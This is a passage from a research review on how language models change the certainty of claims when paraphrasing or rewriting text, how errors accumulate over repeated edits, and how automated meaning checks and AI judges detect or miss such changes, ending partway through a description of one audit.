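A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites where δ isn't zero. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain and 15 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 45%.

The difficulty is in measuring *c*. Older software that scores one text at a time gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it, which leaves almost no room to detect an increase. The team therefore had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the two texts directly:

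1. The model receives the source and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, with no sign of which is which.
2. It reasons about the wording that signals certainty in each text. It then picks a point on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed.
4. If the two answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they favour opposite texts, the pair counts as a tie.

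To validate this judge, 129 people each made the same kind of comparison on 20 pairs of scientific sentences from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge is therefore at least as good a guide to average opinion as one person would be, though people's opinions are not very consistent.

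The judge also reports some shifts that probably aren't there. In an earlier test with a simpler scale, GPT-5.4 mini compared 100 pairs that other models had written to be equally certain. It consistently called the rewrite more certain in 9 pairs and less certain in 4. The judge could therefore account for some of the distortion in the main results, and some of its tilt toward greater certainty.

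### How often certainty shifts

The main experiment used single sentences to make changes in certainty easier to separate from changes in content. Five models each paraphrased 397 findings from scientific papers and also rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for uncertain wording, and rewrote them in plain language for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty shifted in either direction.

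| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "may be" to "is" in a claim that the happiness from a birth may be strongest the first time. Rewrites in news style often turned cautious statements into announcements. Claude changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

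Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama. On science, they raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On radiology, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Cautious sentences have more room than confident ones to gain certainty, so some shift toward certainty is unavoidable when a set of cautious texts is rewritten. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain sources. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain texts, but lowered that of only 20% to 50% of the most certain. The 50% to 75% range is more relevant to a cautious claim like "one survey suggests that the bridge may have shortened commutes".

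These rates include very small changes. Counting only the pairs that the judge called clearly different lowered the distortion rate in the news task from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Among those pairs, four of the five models still shifted certainty upward more often than downward. An older classifier, trained on human ratings of certainty, also gave lower rates, with shifts in about 25% to 36% of the scientific paraphrases. The general tendency therefore seems solid, but how common it is depends heavily on how large a shift has to be to count.

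How far these figures apply to a fluency rewrite also depends on the wording of the prompts. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, but none to keep the meaning. A model that can't copy "these results suggest" has to find another expression, and few expressions carry exactly the same degree of doubt, whereas a fluency rewrite can keep "suggest". The plain-language prompt for radiology was closer to a fluency instruction, since it included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Four of the five models had their lowest distortion on that task.

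### Larger models, whole documents and repeated rewriting

Larger models did not reliably do better. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher with GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than with GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). The direction of the distortion did change, however. GPT-5.4 made claims more certain in only 15.1% of its news rewrites and weakened them about twice as often. On radiology paraphrases, the larger Claude models did about as badly as the small one. Newer models could differ again.

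Models usually choose each token partly by chance. With *greedy decoding*, they always take the likeliest next token, which makes the output more predictable. This setting increased distortion on the scientific tasks by 9% to 20%, and most of the extra shifts were toward greater certainty. The likeliest wording seems to be more confident, so an operator who chooses greedy decoding out of caution may get more overstated claims.

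Belem and colleagues then tested whole texts, which are more like a stitched answer. The models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts and paraphrased or simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched the claims in each source with their counterparts in the rewrite and compared only the matched claims. Certainty shifted in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims from abstracts, and upward shifts were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as downward ones. In the X-ray reports, where most sentences are plain descriptions, certainty shifted in 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences.

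At the rates for abstracts, an answer with 20 claims would contain three to five whose certainty had changed. That rate is at least eight times the 1.4% to 1.8% estimated earlier for merging errors, but the merging study measured whether Wikipedia supported each claim, a test that a slightly overconfident claim could often pass. The document results are also less reliable than those for sentences, because nobody tested the matching step against human judgments and some of the abstracts' rewrites were one-sentence summaries.

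In a final set of runs, each model paraphrased a sentence and then paraphrased its own output, up to five times. With scientific findings, most of the distortion came from the first pass, and the rate then levelled off. With radiology sentences, the distortion kept growing, but only toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one pass and 40% after five. One sentence went from "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" and then to "are present". Each step looks minor, so the total change is easy to overlook.

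The radiology sources contained 4.84 hedging words per 100 words, about three times the 1.54 in the scientific sources, so later passes had more hedges to weaken. That could explain the difference, but the two sets of texts differ in many other ways.

### Why models sound more certain

One proposed cause is genre. Science journalism often drops hedges, and a model trained on it may do the same. This fits the high distortion rates in the news task and the lower rates in radiology, where writers have established conventions for expressing doubt. But human-written news reports of the same findings showed distortion in only 23.9% of cases, well below the rate for any of the models. The human writers had different instructions and sometimes more context, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the models do more than reproduce average journalistic practice. Genre also doesn't readily explain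 why the models strengthen claims in plain paraphrases.

Hedges have also become rarer in academic writing, even though researchers are expected to be cautious. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after chatbots became common, the rate of hedging words in abstracts fell by 22.8%, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. We would expect this if researchers were using models that delete hedges, but the field's habits could also have changed for other reasons.

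A second proposed cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate highly. Raters may prefer answers that sound decisive. As Belem and colleagues note, earlier research on question answering found that models became more likely to use emphatic wording after this kind of training, and that the systems used to score answers marked down expressions of doubt. None of that research tested rewriting. The exceptions also fit this explanation poorly, because Llama and GPT-5.4 are both trained to follow instructions yet weakened claims more often than they strengthened them on some tasks. A direct test would compare one model's rewrites before and after preference training.

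A model might also strengthen the claims it believes and weaken those it doubts. The team asked the models about each scientific claim and combined their stance and confidence into one score. The scores barely correlated with the shifts in certainty in the rewrites (about −0.1). So beliefs alone don't explain the pattern, and an operator can't assume that the overstated claims are ones a well-informed model has good reason to trust. Models may still be reusing familiar phrasings of well-known findings, which they wouldn't have for the lungs of one unknown patient.

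Shortening explains part of the effect, because hedges take up words. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain. But even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases.

Models can often recognise hedges. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash snippets of medical notes and asked it to sort the conditions mentioned into five levels, from definitely absent to under investigation. It chose the right level 78.4% of the time and had the most trouble with "possible" conditions. The same model was much worse at preserving these levels when rewriting whole documents. It may therefore recognise a hedge when asked to classify it but give it little weight when asked to write clearly.

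### Telling the model to keep the hedges

If models can recognise hedges, an obvious remedy is to ask them to keep the hedges. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific tasks by adding three instructions to the prompt, one at a time: to preserve the original text's meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. The figures below are averages across the five models.

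| | Original prompt | All three sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with a shift | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| News rewrites with a shift | 64.3% | 41.9% |

The first two sentences reduced the number of shifts in certainty, but upward shifts were still more common than downward ones. Only the third, which mentions certainty explicitly, made the two nearly equally common. This is strong evidence against relying on a general instruction such as "keep the core content unchanged", since a model can follow one interpretation of it and still make the text sound more certain.

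The average certainty of an answer may stay the same when a model strengthens two claims and weakens two others, but a reader who acts on any of the four is still misinformed. About 40% of the rewrites changed the degree of certainty even with all three sentences in the prompt. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the judge found differences in 13 of the 100 pairs that were meant to be equal. The paraphrasing prompt still told models to avoid copying phrases, which makes it harder to preserve certainty exactly. A prompt that allowed or required the model to copy hedges word for word might do better, but the team didn't try one.

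Du and colleagues provide independent evidence from 1,200 medical documents. They used rule-based software to find 9,184 conditions and the words that showed how certain each was. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then rewrote each document as a handoff summary for another clinician and as a plain version for the patient. In half of the runs, the prompt also included instructions to use only information in the source, not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements", and to improve clarity, grammar, fluency and organisation. This longer prompt therefore resembles the instruction for a fluency rewrite. The ranges in the table cover the three models and include only conditions that the rewrite still mentioned.

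| | Basic prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: same level of certainty | 43.3–45.6% | 56.2–62.5% |
| Summary: now stated as definite | 37.9–41.9% | 23.6–29.3% |
| Patient version: same level of certainty | 33.6–39.0% | 43.4–47.7% |
| Patient version: now stated as definite | 42.7–45.0% | 34.4–40.1% |

The longer prompt helped every model on both tasks and led them to keep more of the conditions. But even in the best result, more than a third of the retained conditions did not match the original's level of certainty. Almost all the measured shifts were towards certainty, and only 1% to 2% of cases expressed more doubt than the original.

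These rates are much higher than the 2% to 5% that Belem and colleagues found in whole X-ray reports, but the two teams counted different things. Most sentences in an X-ray report contain no hedge that a rewrite could drop, whereas Du and colleagues counted only conditions with a phrase marking their certainty. Belem and colleagues also tested uncertain radiology sentences one at a time and found upward shifts in 25% to 30% of them, which is closer to the rates in the table.

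The rates in the table may still be too high. The source had ruled out about 35% of the conditions, as in "no evidence of pneumonia", and it seems unlikely that models so often turned these into definite diagnoses. Du and colleagues explain how they found each condition in a rewrite, but not how they judged the certainty of the new wording. If the software looked for the same list of phrases as before, it would have missed plain substitutes such as "you might have pneumonia", because "might have" isn't on the list. This would also help explain why the patient versions scored worse. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the rates, since the same measure applies to both.

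*Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing*, a smaller qualitative study, had a similar result. It compared edited versions of a scientific text with the original and found that the model changed how firmly the text made its points, even when explicitly told to preserve meaning. The model did this by shifting emphasis, without making factual errors.

### Recording certainty outside the sentence

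A system that writes its own fragments can also record how certain each claim is before the rewrite begins. The third fragment about the town could have three labelled lines: the claim (the bridge shortened commutes), its source (a single survey) and its certainty ("suggested"). The rewriter would then have less reason to mistake the hedge for a matter of style.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for polishing answers. The model receives the original sentences tagged with confidence levels, a draft that expresses those levels in words, and a list of suitable phrases for each level. It has to create smooth transitions and remove repetitive hedges while keeping the exact confidence of every claim. This is far more specific than an instruction to preserve meaning. An answer in which every sentence begins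 "it is possible that" is tiresome to read, and a model asked only for fluency might fix that by deleting most of the hedges.

Evidence that labels help comes from a different task, in which AI agents compress their notes to save space. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the same doubt expressed either as a labelled field or as an aside in brackets, and had a model compress each version among unrelated notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of cases with the label and 14.4% with the aside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Padding the aside with extra words did not help, so the benefit came from making the doubt explicit rather than longer.

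The certainty labels may not help a fluency rewrite by the same amount. Kwon forced the model to fit eight notes into 25 words or even 12, while a rewriter has room to keep every hedge. The model also has to turn the labels back into ordinary prose at the end, and it may use a stronger word when it does. The labels helped least with claims on which sources disagreed, and with Sonnet the benefit for those claims was close to zero. A stitched answer can easily contain such claims because its fragments may draw on different sources, and a single label can't record who doubts a claim and why.

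## Whether damage builds up over repeated passes

A stitched answer may go through several rewrites. A system might smooth each section, then smooth the joined answer, then adjust the tone, and users may ask for further changes. Each pass normally receives only the latest version of the text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sequence a *Markovian generation chain*, because each output depends only on the prompt and the previous output.

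Suppose the first pass changes "the bridge may have shortened commutes" to "the bridge shortened commutes". On the second pass, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will keep the error, because the stronger claim is now part of the content it has to preserve. Unless the system also supplies the original fragments, the model could restore the hedge only by chance. Later passes rarely repair damage, but how much new damage they add depends on the kind of error.

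### Three patterns of damage

Repeated passes could affect an answer with 20 claims in different ways. If errors are independent, each pass might spoil 1.4% of the claims that are still correct, which is the lower rate estimated earlier for merging. The first pass might instead change two claims and later passes none, because the text already has the wording the model tends to produce. Or each pass might have a 2.8% chance of spoiling half of the remaining correct claims, while most passes do no harm.

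| Pattern | Average number of spoiled claims after 1, 3 and 10 passes | Answers with no damage after 1, 3 and 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.3, 0.8, 2.6 | 75%, 43%, 6% |
| One large change, then stability | 2, 2, 2 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Rare severe failures | 0.3, 0.8, 2.6 | 97%, 92%, 75% |

Independent errors and rare severe failures do the same damage on average, but independent errors spread it over more answers. After three passes, independent errors have affected more than half of the answers, usually spoiling only one or two claims in each. Severe failures have affected only 8%, but nearly all of those have lost ten claims. An operator who tested one pass on 20 answers would have a 57% chance of seeing no severe failure. Cutting the passes from three to one reduces the damage in both cases, but would make no difference if all the damage happened in the first pass.

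### DELEGATE-52

The largest experiment on repeated editing is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used edits that a second instruction can undo, so they could measure damage without having people write a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

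Each chain has ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. Every edit starts a new session, where the model receives the current documents, the instruction and some related material it doesn't need. The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

After each round trip, a program compares the result with the original. If *s* is the original and *ŝ* is the version after *k* edits, the score is:

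RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

The similarity function, sim, gives a score from 0 to 1 and is different for each field. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply.

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing about half of the content on average. The three strongest lost about 25%. The table shows their scores as percentages and the share of chains with at least one *critical failure*, a drop of ten points or more in a single round trip.

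| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Chains with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

In most individual chains, the model returned the document almost intact for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, rather than declining slowly and steadily as these averages suggest. Critical failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model, so the results mostly fit the pattern of rare severe failures.

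"Lost" content also includes content that is still there but wrong. For the two Claude models, missing items accounted for only about a quarter of the damage, so checking a document's length would have missed most of it.

The losses slowed over time. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate it would have finished with 56%, but it finished with 71.5%. One reason may be that most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so some edits were repeated. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 make and reverse the same edit ten times, it kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% for a mixture of edits on the same documents. A series of rewrites for flow, order and tone is more like the mixture. The decline continued even with repeated edits, and GPT 5.4 had fallen below 60% after 100 edits.

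The type and length of the document mattered too. Python code was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with ordinary prose, such as a stitched answer. In a separate test on five fields, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% in those of about 10,000.

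These figures don't measure how often a fluency rewrite introduces errors. The benchmark's edits are demanding, and many require the model to sort, calculate or reorganise a whole document. It also excludes requests such as "improve the writing style", because no instruction could reliably undo them. A fluency rewrite should usually be easier, but a program that compares ingredients and amounts might not detect a missing "may".

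In a later clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the team describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure overall ability, success at tasks or results for users. They add that commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. In the original experiment, giving GPT 5.4 tools for running code and editing files lowered its final score from 71.5% to 68.3%, but the team had built only a basic version of such a system.

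There appear to be no published scores for models newer than those in the original experiment. Newer models would probably do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later.

### Repeated translation and rephrasing

Experiments on repeated rewording are closer to a fluency rewrite, though most used small models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested translation. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the claims in each English version against the original.

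One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version produced after ten translations into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000, so the car's value had become the amount of the fine. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

The damage depended heavily on the language. When Llama processed news stories, factual accuracy fell roughly four times as steeply through Thai as through French. In the hardest test, each pass went through four languages and used a random mixture of the two models. Only 5.4% of the claims were still accurate after ten passes, and the loss then levelled off because so few accurate claims remained, with 4% still accurate after 100 passes.

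The team also tested rephrasing in English, which is much closer to a fluency rewrite, using 30 news stories and a prompt to preserve "all the original meaning". The wording quickly moved away from the original, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly settled after 100 passes. Llama working alone preserved the stories best, and chains that combined Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 9B did worst. A system that uses one model to smooth the sections and another to adjust the tone may therefore do more damage than one that uses its better model for both.

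When Llama repeatedly translated 30 stories into French and back, a low temperature and a stricter prompt both reduced the damage. *Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two passes and then stayed stable, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Accuracy held up best when the prompt included an instruction not to "add, omit, or modify any details", and worst when it asked only for a translation.

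A low temperature can make a text stable without making it accurate. When Geng and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences 50 times with greedy decoding, the output usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle of them. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same tendency. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, Llama changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that sentence and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The first pass removed "we" and added a story, and no later pass undid either change. With more randomness, the models kept producing new sentences, which gives later passes more chances to introduce errors.

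In the repeated paraphrases described earlier, certainty soon levelled off for scientific findings but kept rising for X-ray reports.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied changes in style instead of facts. Six models passed 20 texts along chains of 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The team measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became, and looked for *attractors*, values towards which different texts converge. They fitted a straight line to each property:

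final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the property towards an attractor, *I* / (1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures the strength of the pull. For example, if the property is length, *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.25, the attractor is 800 characters. One run of the chain would then shrink a text of 1,600 characters to 1,000 and lengthen one of 400 to 700.

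Rephrasing had the weakest attractors of the three tasks, which is encouraging for fluency rewrites. In the temperature tests, which used Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing. Perez and colleagues found that the effect of one pass was often a poor predictor of the effect of many. A text's difficulty could stay the same after the first pass but change a great deal by the end of the chain.

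Whether damage appears to build up also depends on what researchers measure. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times in a row. Software trained on the rephrased notes remained about as good at predicting whether patients would return to hospital, but became steadily worse at assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on fine details the model had left out.

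### Comparing each pass with the fragments

A system can check each new version against either the previous version or the original fragments. Suppose a source has a certainty of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the check accepts any shift of up to 0.1. If the system compares each version only with the one before, three passes can raise the certainty to 0.5, 0.6 and then 0.7 without failing. If it compares every version with the fragments, the second of those passes fails, and the total shift stays within 0.1 after any number of passes, as long as the check measures certainty correctly.

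Comparing each version with the fragments also gives the system more than one chance to catch an error. If the system compares each version only with the previous one, an error that gets through the first check becomes part of the text that later versions have to match. Comparing with the fragments lets the system catch that error after the second or third pass. Suppose the check misses 40% of errors. If the misses were independent, 6.4% of first-pass errors would survive three checks (0.4³), but 40% would survive if the check always missed the same kinds of error.

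Laban and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such blind spots. When GPT 5.4 compared original and edited documents of similar length, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the benchmark's own scores. Models acting as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

Another option is to give the rewriter the fragments on every pass, so that it can restore a lost hedge. Mohamed, Perez and Laban's teams all passed on only the latest text, so their experiments don't show how much this would help. The longer input could also make the rewrite worse. In DELEGATE-52, removing the unneeded material raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Fragments are more relevant than that material, but research notes or old drafts might not be.

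Editors can also limit what each pass may change. *RevGuard* (2026) sets out tests of whether a model editing documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, changes only the permitted parts, keeps specified text and citations intact, and stays within a limit on the total amount of change. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editor that improves a text through a limited set of small edits, with a penalty for changing the meaning. It scored 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4, and made fewer unnecessary edits (12.4% against 22.1%). GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality, at 4.6 to 4.4.

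The simplest way to avoid accumulated damage is to ask for all the changes in one pass, starting from the fragments. However, combined requests are harder. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, edits that needed one type of operation, such as sorting, averaged 94.0%, while those that needed five averaged 82.6%. Five separate round trips at 94.0% would leave about 73% if the losses were independent, so combining the requests still preserves more. This comparison is rough because the edits were different and losses in real chains tend to slow down.

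## Whether a check can catch what the rewrite changed

A system that stitches answers together still has the fragments after the rewrite, so it can compare the two texts before anyone reads the result. If it shows the claims beside the prose, the reader has to make the comparison. A *meaning check* automates this by using software, or a model acting as judge, to test whether the rewrite has the same content as its source.

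The smooth but unfaithful sentence about the town makes a good test case: "After opening in March 2019, the bridge shortened commutes, attracted residents and ended the ferry." The table shows which of its faults each of five kinds of check should find if the software makes no mistakes.

| Check | Lost hedge | Invented causes | Lost figure and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names and numbers | Missed | Missed | Found |
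| Embedding similarity | Probably missed | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Entailment in both directions | Found | Found | Found |
| Splitting the rewrite into claims | Found | Found if the split keeps the causes | Found only by splitting the fragments too |
| A model as judge | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions |

In practice the software makes many mistakes, and it can also reject a rewrite that is faithful.

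### Matching numbers and comparing embeddings

The simplest check compares the names, numbers and dates in the two texts. The sentence about the town lacks 4%, 2018, 2022 and 2020, so the check reports those omissions. It reports no additions, because the only date in the sentence also appears in the first fragment. A model could satisfy this check by restoring all the numbers while still inventing both causes. For example, it could write that the bridge "attracted about 4% more residents between 2018 and 2022 and ended the ferry in 2020".

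Name matching also raises false alarms. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewritten news articles kept only about half of the originals' named people, places and similar items, but nine of the ten rewrites the researchers read still had the key facts. A fluency rewrite deliberately replaces many names with pronouns, so a low score may mean the rewrite worked as intended.

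Comparing the embeddings of the two texts tolerates this kind of rewording, but it barely registers small words that change a claim. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec's road and car-insurance laws, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). Baral then calculated how much of each measure's working range the edit used up:

margin = (*m*(*s*, *s*) − *m*(*s*, *s′*)) / (*m*(*s*, *s*) − *m*(*s*, *u*))

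One similarity measure gave identical sentences a score of 1.000, edited ones 0.982 and unrelated ones from the same laws 0.193. Editing therefore lowered the score by 0.018, about 2% of the 0.807 gap between identical and unrelated sentences. For all seven embedding-based measures, this percentage was between 2.2% and 3.9%. A threshold loose enough to allow ordinary rewording would let most of these edits through.

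### Entailment in both directions

Some models are trained specifically to judge whether one text entails another. Kasner and Dušek used one in both directions to filter their training examples, and the same method works on a rewrite:

- **Do the fragments entail the rewrite?** In the town example they don't, because no fragment says that the bridge attracted anyone. Failing this test reveals an addition.
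- **Does the rewrite entail each fragment?** It entails the first, about the opening date. It doesn't entail the other three, because it has no 4%, no survey and no 2020. Failing this test reveals an omission.

The first test gives one verdict on the whole text, so it doesn't show which of the claims is wrong.

On Baral's legal edits, an entailment model used 67% of its range, far more than any other measure. But when it compared a sentence with itself, its average score was only 0.78 out of 1. Only 1.3% of these pairs scored 0.99 or more, so a threshold that strict would reject almost every unchanged sentence. Baral also warns that the edits resemble the examples used to train entailment models, so the 67% may overstate how well the model works on other edits.

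Some edits were much harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 measures in the study, deleting a negation changed the score by 33% of its range, but swapping "insurer" and "insured" changed it by only 3.5%. The second figure is rough because there were only 14 swaps, but it suggests the measures could miss a common fault in stitched answers, which is attaching a detail to the wrong person or thing.

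Harmless rewording can also change a score. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) studied six *consistency metrics*, programs that score how well a source supports a summary. They had GPT-4o reword 711 summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their accuracy. A reliable metric would give nearly the same score before and after. The table shows the average scores of four of the metrics on summaries of legal judgments.

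| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Made more concise | Reworded with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

A system that required an AlignScore of at least 0.5 would accept the average legal summary but reject the average paraphrase of one. Paraphrasing changed the average scores of the scientific and science-fiction summaries by at most 0.04, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of text.

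The last column is weaker evidence because some of the negations changed the meaning. In one printed example, GPT-4o changed a statement that certain programs learn from observations of fluid flow into a statement that they do not. An entailment model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, compared with at most 2.3% of the paraphrased ones. Some of the low scores may therefore be correct. Mujahid and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings.

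### Splitting the rewrite into claims

Splitting the rewrite into claims shows where the errors are. A model might divide the sentence about the town into four:

1. The bridge opened in March 2019.
2. The bridge shortened commutes.
3. The bridge attracted residents.
4. The bridge ended the ferry.

For each claim, the system then looks for a fragment that entails it. It finds one for the first claim and none for the others. To find omissions, it also has to split the fragments into claims and look for each one in the rewrite.

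What the check can catch depends on how the model splits the answer into claims. If the model writes "The ferry ended" instead of the fourth claim, the fourth fragment supports it, and the invented cause is never checked. The splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses this by having the model list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before dividing it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a splitter that keeps negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may". The splitter has no access to the source, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.

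In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025), Zheng, Lapata and Pan measured how much a claim-by-claim check can miss. They divided accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had GPT-4o mini retell them as though they had happened in the new order. The resulting story is false even though each event in it is true. They scored each check by how often it rated an accurate summary above a shuffled one, so guessing would score about 50%.

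Zheng and colleagues tested existing checks on shuffled stories. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks them one at a time, scored 50.5%. The same model reading the whole text scored 64.2%, the best result of any existing check they tested. They improved on the existing claim-based checks by adding a separate test of the order of events. The shuffled stories only imply false causes, so a rewrite that states one with "because" should be easier to catch, provided that splitting the text keeps the word.

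Checking more claims also creates more chances for a false alarm. The *Retromorphic Testing* system flags a whole answer if it judges even one claim unfaithful. If such a check wrongly rejected 2% of faithful claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about a third of faithful answers with 20 claims (1 − 0.98²⁰). In *FaithLens* (2025), splitting text into claims improved detection somewhat but took two to four times as long.

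### A model as judge

The most flexible check is to give a model both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. In *Content vs. Form* (2026), models rewrote student essays in other styles, and a judge model was told to ignore style and answer yes or no. Such a judge would probably flag "ended the ferry" as a change in meaning, but it might treat the missing "may" as style, just as a rewriter might.

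*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges often miss edits that make a claim go further than its evidence. Seven models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, judged scientific claims before and after such edits, and three people confirmed the direction of each edit. On average, the judges changed their verdict for only 32% of these edits, compared with 5.5% of edits to format, word order or tone. The rate was 44.5% for strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", but only 21% for deleted hedges. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of the edits that strengthened claims. The paper should be read with some care, because its abstract reports a result about prompting for accuracy that the body lists as not yet measured.

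The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Baral gave a DeepSeek model a list of error types and had it rate the altered legal sentences out of ten, deducting one point for each error. The ratings averaged 6.7, even though each edit changed who had a duty, what a rule covered or something equally important. Under that scheme, a reversed rule loses only one point. Without the list, the same model used 69% of its range instead of 42%. The model also rated sentences lower when a duty became a permission (4.7) than when a permission became a duty (8.0).

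### Kaliutau's paired audit

These experiments mostly test small edits in otherwise unchanged text, whereas a fluency rewrite changes nearly every sentence. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether that makes an error harder to catch. The audit used 80 short passages written by language models, with one word or phrase altered in each:

- 40 edits changed how likely or possible something was, such as "may" becoming "will".
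- 29 changed a frequency or quantity, such as "often" becoming "always".
- 11 changed precision, such as "roughly" becoming "exactly".

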